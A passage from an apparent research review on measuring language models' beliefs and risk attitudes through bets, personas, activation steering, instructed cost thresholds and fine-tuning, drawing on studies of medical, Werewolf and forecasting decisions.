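The inferred weights followed the intended ones closely overall, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in a separate set of simple choice tasks. The match was best at the extremes. Characters meant to care only about reducing inequality had an average inferred weight of 0.98 in the games, where the target was 1. But characters with intended weights of one third and one half on money had inferred weights of 0.47 and 0.48, so the language models hardly distinguished them. When Abels and colleagues fixed the weights at their intended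 values, their model predicted new choices less well, which suggests that the differences between inferred and intended weights reflected real behaviour.

A persona's effect also depended on the task. The persona meant to care only about the environment placed an average weight of 0.99 on it in one game and 0.42 in another.

None of this involved attitudes to risk, but two lessons probably carry over. First, a persona that looks risk-neutral in lotteries may not be risk-neutral in bets on events, so it would need to be tested across several tasks. Second, risk neutrality is a single point between caution and boldness, so a description may fail to produce it exactly, as the descriptions of middling weights failed to produce theirs. But neutrality can also be described as giving zero weight to the spread of payoffs, and some zero weights were recovered well in the games. Experiments would be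 needed to tell which comparison is closer.

A model may also adopt a character's manner without its preferences. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had open models divide a sum of money with another player who could not punish a low offer. Most offered close to half, although a purely self-interested player would offer nothing. The researchers then assigned the models 60 detailed personas. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in offers from Google's Gemma 3, but less than 6% for each of the other six models tested. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, still offered 45% and justified it in the language of professional judgement. A model cast as a trader could likewise write fluently about expected value and still choose cautiously.

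### Changing activations instead of the prompt

Cook and colleagues compared personas with two other ways of changing the same choices. The first, which they call masking, changes the story but keeps the payoffs. When they rewrote the division game as a currency trader deciding what discount to offer a buyer, most offers moved towards zero. The models' written reasoning suggested that masking worked partly because the models no longer recognized a famous experiment. Payne removed the stories from his gambles for a similar reason. For bets, a mask could turn a pension fund's decision into an abstract choice between numbers, although Cook and colleagues needed much trial and error to find a good mask.

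The other method changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Cook and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in activations, called a control vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model answered a new question moved its offers towards zero, and subtracting it moved them towards half. The vector came from the currency version of the game but also worked on the original. Even Gemma 3, which offered nothing by default, began to share when the multiple was extreme.

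Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, made a similar comparison for risk, using emotions. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. In a neutral state it was close to risk-neutral, switching sharply from the sure amount to the gamble where their expected values crossed. A prompt telling it to be afraid made it refuse nearly every gamble, whatever the odds, and milder wording did not reliably soften the effect. When given an angry character, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. Adding fear through the activations also made the model more cautious, but the exponent fell gradually as the researchers added more, and the model still responded to expected value. However, these effects were smaller and less reliable than those of prompting.

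A persona that never gambles is useless for measuring belief, because its choices show only that its credence lies below the lowest threshold offered. Hartley and colleagues had the same problem when they offered GPT-4o lists of sure amounts. The personality prompts often made it accept or reject every one, which is partly why they asked it for a price instead.

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) derived their steering vectors from the model's own choices. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct chose repeatedly between two gambles, each paying $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. Each round paired the gamble it had just chosen with a new random one, so the gambles it kept choosing formed a map of its preferences. They then used regression to find the activations that best predicted this map, and took the coefficients as the vectors.

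Adding the vector raised the probability of choosing the risky option, and subtracting it lowered that probability. A vector made from words associated with risk and safety had little effect on choices. Cook and colleagues' vectors may have worked better because they came from whole decision problems rather than single words.

Taking more risks doesn't always bring a model closer to risk neutrality. One of Zhu and colleagues' test gambles offered an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and another an 80% chance of losing $4,000 against a sure loss of $3,000. A risk-neutral agent takes the gamble over gains and refuses the one over losses, so a vector that pushes the model towards the risky option in both brings it closer to neutrality in the first and further away in the second. Given the smooth response in Tak and colleagues' experiment, an experimenter could still plausibly adjust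 the dose until lottery choices over gains matched expected value. Writing "slightly" in a prompt can't do this. Adjusting the dose requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't give to outsiders.

### Whether a persona can straighten the curve

In these experiments, no persona made a cautious model risk-neutral. The models with nearly straight curves either had no persona, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, or were unaffected by the one they had, as OLMo was. GPT-4o stayed near neutral with a high-openness persona, but it was already near neutral without one. In Cook and colleagues' division game, Gemma 3 already maximized its payoff without a persona, and adding personas raised its offers.

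The researchers mostly wanted human-like variety, so they did not test the most obvious risk-neutral candidates, such as an insurer who prices each policy at its expected cost. An occupation alone may not be specific enough to convey risk neutrality. One of Liu and colleagues' test characters is a professional poker player whom they describe as cautious when ahead and bold when behind. A description could remove the ambiguity, for example by specifying that the character values each dollar exactly as much as the last, but this would amount to an instruction to be risk-neutral, and the name and job would add nothing except possible side effects.

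### Whose credence the bet measures

The most serious side effect of a persona would be a change in the model's beliefs. Suppose a model with no persona has a credence of 0.5 that a bridge will open on time. A prompt casts it as a risk-neutral building contractor, and the model judges that a contractor would put the chance at 0.6. It then prices a ticket that pays 100 if the bridge opens on time at 60, and the opposite ticket at 40. The prices add up to 100, and the model would also pass any test of risk neutrality that uses stated probabilities. The experimenter would correctly infer a credence of 0.6 from the prices, but this would be the credence the model attributes to the contractor, not the 0.5 it has without the persona.

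None of these experiments asked a model for the probability of the same event with and without a persona, so there is no direct evidence of how often personas change a model's probability estimates. Some indirect evidence suggests that they could. Hartley and colleagues cite work in which models posing as experts outperformed models posing as non-experts on a reasoning task, and Cook and colleagues cite an experiment in which demographic roles changed the beliefs a model expressed. If a role can change a model's answer, it can probably also change how likely the model says an answer is.

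In Dubedy's slot machine experiment, GPT-4.1 had to estimate the odds itself. Since a win doubled the bet, a risk-neutral player should play whenever it thinks a win is more likely than not. The poor character's long sessions could therefore reflect optimism about the odds as well as a preference for risk. On average, the model reported a positive expected reward when it played and a negative one when it stopped. The differences in risk scores can't separate the two explanations because the scores, like the ratings from Wang and colleagues' trained models, combine the chance of a loss with its severity, and a loss is more severe for a player with only $50.

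Steering a model's activations may have the same side effect. Zhu and colleagues report that their vectors also changed how Gemma rated the riskiness of everyday events such as cheating in an exam. These ratings are not probabilities either, but a method meant to change only the attitude to gambles should not have affected them. The vector derived from the model's choices affected gambles most at layer 39 and ratings most at layer 8, so it might be possible to change one without the other.

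Tak and colleagues' fitted curves raise a further difficulty. Besides the utility exponent a, they estimated how the model weights a stated probability p, using the function

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^c),

which equals p when b and c are both 1. Under the fear prompt, even a high stated probability received a low weight. An agent with this function is indifferent between a sure amount S and a chance p of winning G when w(p) × G^a = S^a, and so when

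S/G = exp(−(b/a)(−ln p)^c).

The price depends on b and a only through their ratio. With c = 1, an agent with a = 0.5 and b = 1 sells a 50% chance of 100 for 25, and so does an agent with a = 1 and b = 2. The first has a sharply curved utility function, while the second has a straight one but treats 50% as if it were 25%. Prices for gambles that pay something in both outcomes can be used to distinguish the two agents, but prices for a ticket that pays in only one outcome can't. In the bet on the bridge, where the prompt gives no probability, a third agent that has a straight utility function and believes the probability is 0.25 would also name a price of 25.

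A persona may often leave the model's underlying estimate intact. Tak and colleagues give the example of a model under a fear prompt that works out that the gamble has the higher expected value, then turns it down because the user wants it to show fear. Such a model has kept its own estimate and is playing a role. When a character has no special connection to a topic, such as bridges, the model's best guess about what the character believes may match its own belief.

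An experimenter can test whether a persona changes the model's credence by giving the model several risk-neutral characters with different backgrounds, such as a contractor, an insurer and a professional gambler. If all of them price the ticket at about 50, as the model does without a persona, the personas probably haven't changed the credence. If the contractor's price is 60 and the insurer's is 40, the prices reflect what the model expects contractors and insurers to believe.

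## Instructed payoffs and thresholds when the model must judge the probability itself

Models sometimes have to judge for themselves how likely it is that a bridge will open on time, that a patient is ill or that another player in a game is lying. When researchers have asked models to act on such judgments, they have mostly specified the payoffs, the penalty for each mistake or the probability above which the model should act, rather than an attitude to risk, and then checked whether its decisions fit. Such an instruction leaves the model less to interpret than a persona does, because a risk-neutral agent's decision follows from its credence and the numbers in the prompt. But the researcher has to infer the credence, so a decision that looks wrong may come from an unusual credence or from a failure to follow the instruction.

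### One decision in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases from each of three fields. The medical cases describe people from a United States health survey, such as a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and the model judges whether the person has chronic kidney disease. The game cases are transcripts of Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the rest try to identify them. The model judges whether a named player is a werewolf. The forecasting cases describe two versions of a social science experiment, and the model judges whether version A produced a higher average response than version B.

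For each case, the models answered 16 prompts, each asking for written reasoning before the answer. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, one as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, without guidance on when to do so. The other twelve asked for a decision using each of three wordings with each of four values of a number r.

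The three wordings described earlier are a stated threshold for screening the patient, a bet that gains r points or loses one, and a statement that missing a case is r times as costly as screening a healthy person. In the cost wording, the average cost is 1 − p for screening and rp for not screening, so the threshold is again 1/(r + 1). Setting r to 2, 4, 9 and 19 gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

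In one of the Werewolf cases, the model advises Alex, who is not a werewolf. Seven players are left, and two of the other six are werewolves, so the chance that Jamie is one of them is one third before the conversation reveals anything. At r = 2, a risk-neutral adviser would be indifferent to betting that Jamie is a werewolf, and a slightly cautious one would decline. At r = 4, the risk-neutral adviser should recommend the bet.

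None of these prompts mentions risk or expected value. The bet wording gives the model payoffs without telling it how to use them, so it measures the model's own attitude to risk when the model has estimated the event's probability itself. The threshold wording has no payoffs and serves as a control.

### Fitting one belief to sixteen answers

To compare the wordings, Smolin and Wilder need an estimate of what the language model believes about each case. They assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, rather than simply using the number the model reports. They also assume that all 16 answers depend on z with some noise and that, once z is fixed, the answer to one prompt carries no further information about the answer to another.

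For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

log-odds(yes) = α + β × log-odds(z),

where the log-odds of a probability q is ln(q/(1 − q)), and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each prompt has its own α and β. The fitted threshold is the value of z at which the model says yes half the time, which happens when log-odds(z) = −α/β.

Suppose a model's responses to a prompt have β = 4 and α = 2.77. Its threshold is one third, and it says yes about 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and about 6% of the time when z is 0.2. A second model with β = 1 and α = 0.69 has the same threshold but says yes 67% of the time at 0.5 and 33% at 0.2. The two models are equally cautious, but the second is much less reliable. Someone who saw only one decision from each could easily mistake that unreliability for a different attitude to risk.

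Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z by assuming that the reported probability equals z on average. A fitted threshold of 40% therefore means that the model switches where it would typically report 40%. If the model generally reported higher probabilities than it acted on, all its fitted thresholds would be too high. Comparing two wordings largely avoids this problem, since a bias in the reported numbers affects both.

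They fitted the model on about two thirds of the cases and tested it on unseen cases, inferring z from one kind of answer and predicting the other kind. For the strongest language models, this ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker language models' decisions still rose with z, but much more noisily. For the best language models, the reported number alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

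Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which hardly improved the predictions. This is relevant to risk because predicting a model that was bold about some patients and cautious about others, for reasons unrelated to their chance of illness, would have required a second number. Steady caution across every case would appear in the thresholds rather than in this test.

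A harder test used two of the wordings to predict decisions in the third. For this they replaced the separate settings for each prompt with a single formula,

log-odds(yes) = α + β × [log-odds(z) − log-odds(τ)],

where τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. A model that follows its instructions exactly has α = 0. One with β = 4 and α = −1 would need a belief of about 39% before acting on an instructed threshold of 33.3%. Because α and β are now the same for every wording, the predictions fail if the model treats a bet differently from a stated threshold.

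For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate, explaining roughly 60% to 80% of the variance in decisions, even on test cases from a field the formula had not been fitted to. The predictions also ranked cases almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of risk neutrality, because a model that required ten extra percentage points before every bet would still rank its cases in the same order. For the less capable models, accuracy dropped significantly.

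### Why a bet might need a higher probability

Smolin and Wilder illustrate the fitted thresholds with Google's small Gemma 3 4B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, and the strongest models showed little difference between wordings. The weaker models departed further from the instructions. One such departure, the higher thresholds for bets mentioned earlier, could reflect risk aversion.

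The cost wording offers a way to check this, although Smolin and Wilder don't use it that way. A cautious agent needs a probability higher than 1/(r + 1) to accept the bet, where r is a gain. In the cost wording, r is a loss, and a concave utility curve makes losing r points more than r times as bad as losing one, so the cautious agent screens the patient at a lower probability than a risk-neutral agent would. The table gives the thresholds for an agent with a utility exponent of 0.5 that starts with 20 points and counts the costs as points lost.

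| r | Threshold wording | Bet wording | Cost wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 34.2% | 33.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 21.0% | 19.3% |
| 9 | 10.0% | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| 19 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 3.2% |

If a model's caution comes from a curved utility function, its thresholds should be above the instructed value for bets and below it for costs. The gaps are small for this agent, so measuring them would take many cases. They would be larger for an agent that imagined a smaller balance.

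Loss aversion, by contrast, would raise the threshold for the bet, as the previous section showed, but leave the cost threshold at r = 2 at 33.3%, because both mistakes in the cost wording are losses and the extra weight cancels. Reluctance to recommend gambling on a stranger's kidneys would also raise only the bet threshold. To separate loss aversion from this reluctance, an experimenter could replace the bet with a choice between a sure payment and a ticket, which removes the possible loss but still involves a bet.

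The wording of the bet could also contribute, because the final question is whether the model would recommend the bet rather than take it. Mikaelson and colleagues found that several models became more cautious when choosing for someone else. That makes Terra's steadiness more impressive, but the stakes were only points. No bet had a threshold above one third, so the experiment doesn't show what Terra would do if it had to risk four points to win one.

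*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a more uniform kind of caution. Models estimated their chance of succeeding at a task and decided whether to accept a contract to do it. The analysis starts from the fact that a rational agent is indifferent to a contract when its estimate equals its decision threshold p*. If success would add g to the agent's balance w and failure would take away l, then

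u(w) = p* × u(w + g) + (1 − p*) × u(w − l).

Equations like this one, collected at different balances, give the whole utility curve. Every model's curve implied risk aversion at every balance, though for most models the aversion weakened at debts of more than two units.

These curves depend on the models' self-reported probabilities. Suppose a contract gains or loses the same amount, so that a risk-neutral agent should accept above 50%. A model that acts on a credence of 0.5 but reports 0.7 will seem to need a 70% chance before it accepts, and the calculation will give it a concave utility curve even if its real one is straight. The method therefore can't distinguish overconfident reports from cautious decisions. Smolin and Wilder's comparison between wordings doesn't have this weakness, which is a good reason to prefer it for judging whether a model follows an instruction.

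### The belief can change between runs

A bet measures the model's belief at the time of the bet, which may differ from its belief in another run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about 30 cases from each field, five separate times per case, without settling on a number. They then drew five separate probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

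This matters when a model prices a ticket on an event and a ticket against it. If the two prices come from separate runs, the model may estimate the probability at 0.6 in one run and 0.45 in the other, and the prices will not add up to 100 even if its utility is linear and each run is coherent. Averaging over many runs would remove most of this noise. Alternatively, the experimenter could offer both tickets after the same reasoning. In the Smolin and Wilder experiment, evidence from the same reasoning generally predicted a model's answers better than evidence from different reasoning, sometimes by a large margin, though both predicted them better than chance.

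### Inferring costs from diagnoses

In the threshold, bet and cost wordings, the experimenter supplies the trade-off and measures the probability at which the model acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, instead took the model's reported probability as its belief and asked what costs would explain its decisions. Wilder is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.

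Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on cases from four medical tasks covering structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. In one context, the model reported the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it gave a diagnosis and reported whether it was able to make one. If it reported that it was not, they counted the decision as a deferral.

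They assume that a model pays c_FP for diagnosing a healthy patient as ill, c_FN for missing an illness, and c_defer for deferring, and that a correct diagnosis costs nothing. With a belief of p that the patient is ill, the expected costs are

- c_FP × (1 − p) for a diagnosis of illness,
- c_FN × p for a diagnosis of no illness,
- c_defer for deferring, whatever the truth is.

If a false diagnosis of illness costs 1, a missed illness costs 3 and deferring costs 0.3, for example, a model should diagnose illness when p is above 0.7, rule it out when p is below 0.1, and defer in between. Deferring is like the sure amount in a lottery choice, because its cost doesn't depend on whether the patient is ill. If deferring cost more than 0.75, the model should never defer, and should diagnose illness whenever p is above 0.25.

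Real models don't switch so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues make the probability of each action proportional to e^(−expected cost) and find the costs that make the observed decisions most likely. Scaling up all the costs and the noise by the same factor would predict the same decisions, so only the ratios between costs are meaningful. Yamin and colleagues report the costs of a missed illness and of deferring, each relative to the cost of a false alarm.

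Without any instruction about costs, several models deferred on almost every patient in some tasks, which the fit can only explain by assigning deferral almost no cost. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models for their relative costs, all four gave a higher ratio of the cost of a missed illness to that of a false alarm than their decisions implied. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, the costs it reported for a task in general matched only 24% of its decisions, while the costs inferred from its decisions matched 82%. An experimenter therefore can't check whether an instruction about risk worked by asking the model if it is now risk-neutral.

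Any systematic error in the reported probabilities also distorts the inferred costs. If a model reports half the odds it acts on, the method will infer a cost ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms that is twice the real one. Yamin and colleagues added random noise to the reported probabilities and found that shifts of about 10% changed the inferred ratios by at most 1% to 2.5%. Averaging five reports per patient changed them by less than 2%. These checks suggest that noise has little effect, but they can't rule out a consistent bias.

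### What happens when the prompt dictates the costs

Yamin and colleagues then added a list of costs to the decision prompt and re-estimated the implied costs. They measured how far the cost ratio moved from its old value toward the instructed one on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model reached the target. Suppose a model's decisions implied that missing an illness was 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt set the ratio at 2. A new ratio of 4 would score 0.5, a ratio of 1 would score 1.5 because it overshoots the target, and a ratio of 16 would score −0.5 because it moves away from the target. They count scores from 0.8 to 1.2 as roughly on target, which here means a ratio between about 1.5 and 2.6.

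The models' implied ratios usually moved towards the target, but often stopped short or went past it, and in a sizeable minority of settings they moved the wrong way. They moved the wrong way more often for the ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms than for the cost of deferral. GPT-5 at high effort was the most likely to end up near the target, and GPT-5 at minimal effort was the most likely to stop short. Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to go too far, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move the wrong way.

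The prompt lists the costs but does not tell the model to minimize the expected cost, so a cautious model could accept the list and still choose differently from a risk-neutral one. For instance, suppose the prompt sets costs of 1, 3 and 0.3 for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral, but the model raises each cost to the power 1.5 when weighing its options. It will then act as if the costs were 1, 5.2 and 0.16, and defer whenever p is between about 0.03 and 0.84, instead of between 0.1 and 0.7.

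The measure of progress would not identify this as caution. A move to 5.2 overshoots the target of 3 if the model's earlier decisions implied that a missed illness was twice as bad as a false alarm, but falls short if they implied a ratio of 8. Overshooting or undershooting alone is therefore not evidence about the model's attitude to risk. Evidence would have to come from a pattern across instructed costs, in which implied ratios are above the target when the target is greater than 1 and below it when the target is less than 1.

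Yamin and colleagues tested whether their account explained the benefits of prompting by predicting how much the instruction would reduce each model's total cost, measured against the patients' true conditions. They kept the model's reported beliefs fixed, replaced its implied costs with the instructed ones, and simulated an agent that always chose the action with the lowest expected cost. The predicted reductions correlated with the actual ones at 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs implied by the model's decisions after the instruction.

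The higher figure is partly a product of the method. The costs used for the prediction come from the same decisions whose benefit it predicts, so no one could have made that prediction before running the experiment. It does show that changing the costs while keeping the original beliefs can account for most of the instruction's effect. This fits the aim of an instruction about risk, which is to change how the model values outcomes, not what it believes. But the first figure is the relevant one for an experimenter who wants to assume that an instruction has worked, and predictions made on that assumption were only moderately good.

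### Probabilities reported alongside a cost list

To test the conclusion that the models' beliefs had not changed, Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probability in a prompt that listed the costs. When a model answered the question without costs repeatedly, its reported probabilities typically differed by 0.09 to 0.11. Its answers with and without costs differed by 0.11 for GPT-5 at high effort, hardly more than its normal variation, but by 0.16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.22 for Llama 4 Scout.

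The two sets of reports also differed in how well they accounted for the model's decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes that if a reported probability is the belief behind a decision, then learning the patient's true condition should not help predict that decision. If it does help, the model must have used information about the patient that its reported probability left out. By this test, reports given alongside the costs were worse than plain reports for both versions of GPT-5 and especially for DeepSeek-R1, but slightly better for Llama. Both sets of reports implied similar costs, except for Llama. Yamin and colleagues therefore used the plain reports in their main analysis, and an experimenter who wants a baseline belief to compare with an instructed bet would have reason to do the same.

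### What happens when the prompt supplies the probability

In two further sets of runs, Yamin and colleagues removed the list of costs and put a probability in the decision prompt. One set used a reference probability they had calculated from patient data or from networks built with clinicians. The other used the model's own estimate, given in a separate context. For each type of run, the table shows the share of each model's decisions that match the costs inferred from those decisions.

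| Model | Patient description only | With instructed costs | With reference probability | With model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 74.6% | 77.3% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 77.4% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 76.7% | 90.6% | 85.0% |

When the prompt stated the probability, GPT-5 at high effort behaved almost perfectly as though it had fixed costs and chose the action with the lowest expected cost. Its behavior probably differed from the runs with only a description partly because its belief was now known exactly. In the description-only runs, Yamin and colleagues compare a decision from one context with a probability from another, and the model may have reached a different estimate when deciding. A cautious reading of the 74.6% is therefore that it combines real inconsistency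 with ordinary variation between runs.

A model can also be highly consistent for trivial reasons. If it defers for every patient, its decisions will all match a fitted deferral cost of nearly zero, whatever probabilities it estimates. This may be why GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 98.6% on the diabetes task when given only a description, and 72% when Yamin and colleagues gave it its own estimate.

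Supplying the probability also changed the costs implied by the models' decisions, which matters more for instructed bets. The models became more decisive, which implied a higher cost of deferring. If the number had only corrected the models' beliefs, their earlier implied costs should have been enough to predict the benefit, but predictions made this way correlated with the real benefits at −0.26. When Yamin and colleagues also used the new implied costs, the correlation was 0.75, though this prediction again relies on the decisions it is meant to explain.

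The change happened even when the number was GPT-5's own estimate. The estimate presumably gave the model no new information about the patient, but the prompt presented it as a probability that "has been estimated", without saying by whom. The model may have given the number more weight than a guess it had just made, and so deferred less. Alternatively, seeing any number may have led it to apply a cut-off instead of its usual clinical caution.

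Either explanation weakens the case for using a utility curve measured in lotteries to interpret bets on events. In these medical tasks, the same models facing the same patients seemed to value deferral differently once they saw a probability. A model instructed to be risk-neutral could pass every lottery test and still be too cautious about a patient or a bridge, because the lottery itself had removed some of the caution. The effect might be smaller for a more recent model betting points on a game, since the four models date from 2025 and deferring is common in medicine.

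### A plain instruction to be risk-neutral

No known study simply tells a model to be risk-neutral and then offers it bets on events whose probability it must judge. One may exist, since this small literature is growing quickly, but the published tests have instead specified payoffs, thresholds or costs.

The closest example is the chain-of-thought prompt from the study in which Yamin and colleagues trained small models, which tells the model to choose by expected value. One version includes worked examples. In one, the model pays a certain 50 rather than accept a 20% chance of losing 300, because −50 is better than −60. In another, it turns down a sure 100 for a bet worth 155 on average. A risk-averse agent would also pay the 50, so only the second example asks for a choice that a cautious model would not make anyway. The prompt prescribes a calculation and never mentions risk, so it can't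 show whether a model told only to ignore risk would know what to do.

Some tests attach payoffs to the model's own answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A risk-neutral model should answer when its credence in being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 80% for λ = 4. These thresholds are higher than Smolin and Wilder's, which never exceeded one third. But one of the two prompts describes the model as "a careful expert test-taker", and a careful person might abstain even when answering has the higher expected score. Any effect of the word "careful" would shift the measured threshold.

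An experimenter can also ask the model only for a forecast and use a formula to set the bet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) does this for prediction markets, with a formula in which a parameter γ sets the attitude to risk. Suppose a model forecasts a 60% chance of an event, and a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 50 cents. At γ = 0 (risk neutrality), the formula puts the whole stake on the event, because each dollar returns $1.20 on average. At γ = 1, it puts 60% of the stake on the event and 40% against it, whatever the market price. This method lets the researchers set the risk attitude exactly, but the bets contain no information about the model beyond its forecast.

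Smolin and Wilder's design could test the plain instruction with little change. An experimenter would pick a model that bets too cautiously, such as one of the weaker ones in their study, and add a sentence to all 16 prompts telling it to be indifferent to risk. If the sentence removes the caution, the fitted threshold for bets should fall to the one for the threshold wording, which should not change because that wording has no payoffs. If both thresholds fall, the sentence has probably made the model readier to act in general. If the reported probabilities also change, the model may have treated the sentence as information about how likely the disease is.

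## Whether a bet under instruction reports a belief or repeats a stated probability

Suppose a model told to maximize expected value says that a bridge has a 70% chance of opening on time, then prices a ticket that pays 100 points if it does at 70 points. Both answers may come from one underlying estimate, or the model may have multiplied the 70% it had just stated by the payoff. Several teams have collected probabilities and bets on the same events from the same models, and have found when the two agree and, in some cases, why.

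### Two errors behind one wrong choice

Payoffs can shift a model's probability or lead it to make a choice that contradicts the probability given alongside it. Yamin and colleagues measured these two errors separately in a study of small models.

Let p_E be the average of five probabilities that the model gives from the evidence alone, and p' the probability it gives alongside its decision. The first error is the average distance between p_E and p'. The second is the share of decisions that differ from the risk-neutral choice at p', so a model can score perfectly on it even if p' is far from p_E.

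The 200 cases are records written out as prose, ten from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, machine failures and hospital readmissions. Yamin and colleagues combined every case with five pairs of costs, which set the risk-neutral threshold at 0.091, 0.167, 0.5, 0.833 or 0.909. They also described each decision in eight ways, including buying insurance, taking a bookmaker's bet and choosing between a flat fee and a contingent one. The threshold never appears in the prompts. They tested six models, three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

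One case describes a 27-year-old student with no scholarship who passed none of nine courses over two semesters. The model plays an academic adviser who can offer support or do nothing. The loss is 100 for offering unnecessary support and 1,000 for doing nothing if the student then drops out. If p is the probability that the student drops out, the expected loss is 100 × (1 − p) for offering support and 1,000 × p for doing nothing. These expected losses are equal at p = 100/1,100, or about 0.091.

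A model might put the chance of dropping out at 0.85 from the record alone, write 0.65 after seeing the costs, and then do nothing. It has made two errors. Its probability moved by 0.20 when it saw the costs, and its choice contradicts the 0.65, at which doing nothing loses 650 on average and offering support loses 35. If it had offered support, it would have made only the first error, and the decision would not reveal it, because offering support has the lower expected loss at every probability above 0.091.

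Some choices counted as errors could come from caution. In the earlier threshold table, an agent with a utility exponent of 0.5 takes a contingent fee of 1,100 over a flat fee of 100 only when the probability is above 0.30. At 0.2 it takes the flat fee, which counts as a contradiction. But if beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this much caution would produce errors in only about 16% of such choices. Without written reasoning, the error rates were a quarter to a half, and choosing at random would produce a half.

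An expected-value prompt reduced self-contradictions to 5% to 8% of decisions for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models. The three smaller models still contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions, even when the prompt included worked examples.

### What the bet measures when the probability has moved

The same prompts did much less to keep the probability stable. To allow for chance, as mentioned earlier, Yamin and colleagues estimate how large the average distance would be if payoffs had no effect:

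√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5),

where σ_C is the spread of repeated answers to the decision prompt and σ_A the spread of repeated answers to the question without payoffs. If both spreads are 0.1, chance alone gives an average distance of about 0.087. They then subtract the square of this figure from the square of the observed distance and take the root, so an observed distance of 0.20 leaves 0.18 beyond noise.

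Across the six models, the movement beyond noise was 0.10 to 0.27 with prompts that asked for an expected-value calculation and 0.16 to 0.24 without written reasoning. The movement was smallest in some of the larger models.

An instructed bet may not reveal the probability a model would give from the evidence alone. Suppose a model would say 0.35 without seeing the payoffs but says 0.50 once the prompt includes them, and then applies the payoffs without error. It will switch from the bet to the sure amount at a threshold of 0.50, matching its stated probability. An observer will infer a credence of 0.50, although the model would have said 0.35 without the bet.

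Averaging over many bets would remove this error only if movements in opposite directions cancel out. They won't if a large possible loss consistently makes an event seem more likely. The measure uses absolute distances, so it doesn't show whether the movements cancel.

### Training a model to act on its own number

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples built from the models' own answers. Each example paired p_E, the model's probability from the evidence alone, with the risk-neutral action at that probability. In one version, the target was just the probability and the action. In the other, it was a piece of the model's earlier reasoning, with the final probability set to p_E and a calculation using the payoffs added at the end.

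Training reduced both errors. After training with written calculations, the three models that had done best with prompting misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases when the decision was described in a way the training had covered. Models trained to give short answers shifted their probabilities by only 0.02 to 0.12 beyond noise.

When the subject was new, the short-answer models applied the payoffs almost as well as on familiar subjects, with error rates within 3 percentage points for five of the six, but their probabilities moved two to three times as much. When the type of decision was new, their probabilities stayed nearly as stable as on familiar ones, but they chose the wrong action 16% to 43% of the time. So an experimenter who trains a model on insurance and contingent fees can't assume that it will choose correctly when offered a bookmaker's bet.

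A fine-tuned model is a better adviser, but its bets are worse evidence of a belief separate from the probability it states. If the training taught it to write a probability and compute its choice from it, agreement between the two shows only that the training worked. The greater stability of the stated probability is still useful, because if the probability stated beside a bet is close to the one the model gives without payoffs, an observer at least recovers the model's ordinary answer.

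### Tests that hold for any utility function

The decision error above assumes risk neutrality, so a cautious model can fail it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, avoids this by allowing the agent any utility function that depends only on the action and the true state of the world. The agent may also choose with some noise. Formally, it picks a probability λ_a for each action a so as to maximize

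Σ λ_a × (expected utility of a) − C(λ),

where C is a convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions. One choice of C gives the rule from the medical cost estimates in the previous section, where the chance of an action falls exponentially with its expected cost.

In this formula, the evidence about a patient matters only through the agent's belief. The test in the previous section relies on this. Once the reported probability is known, the decision should add no information about who is ill.

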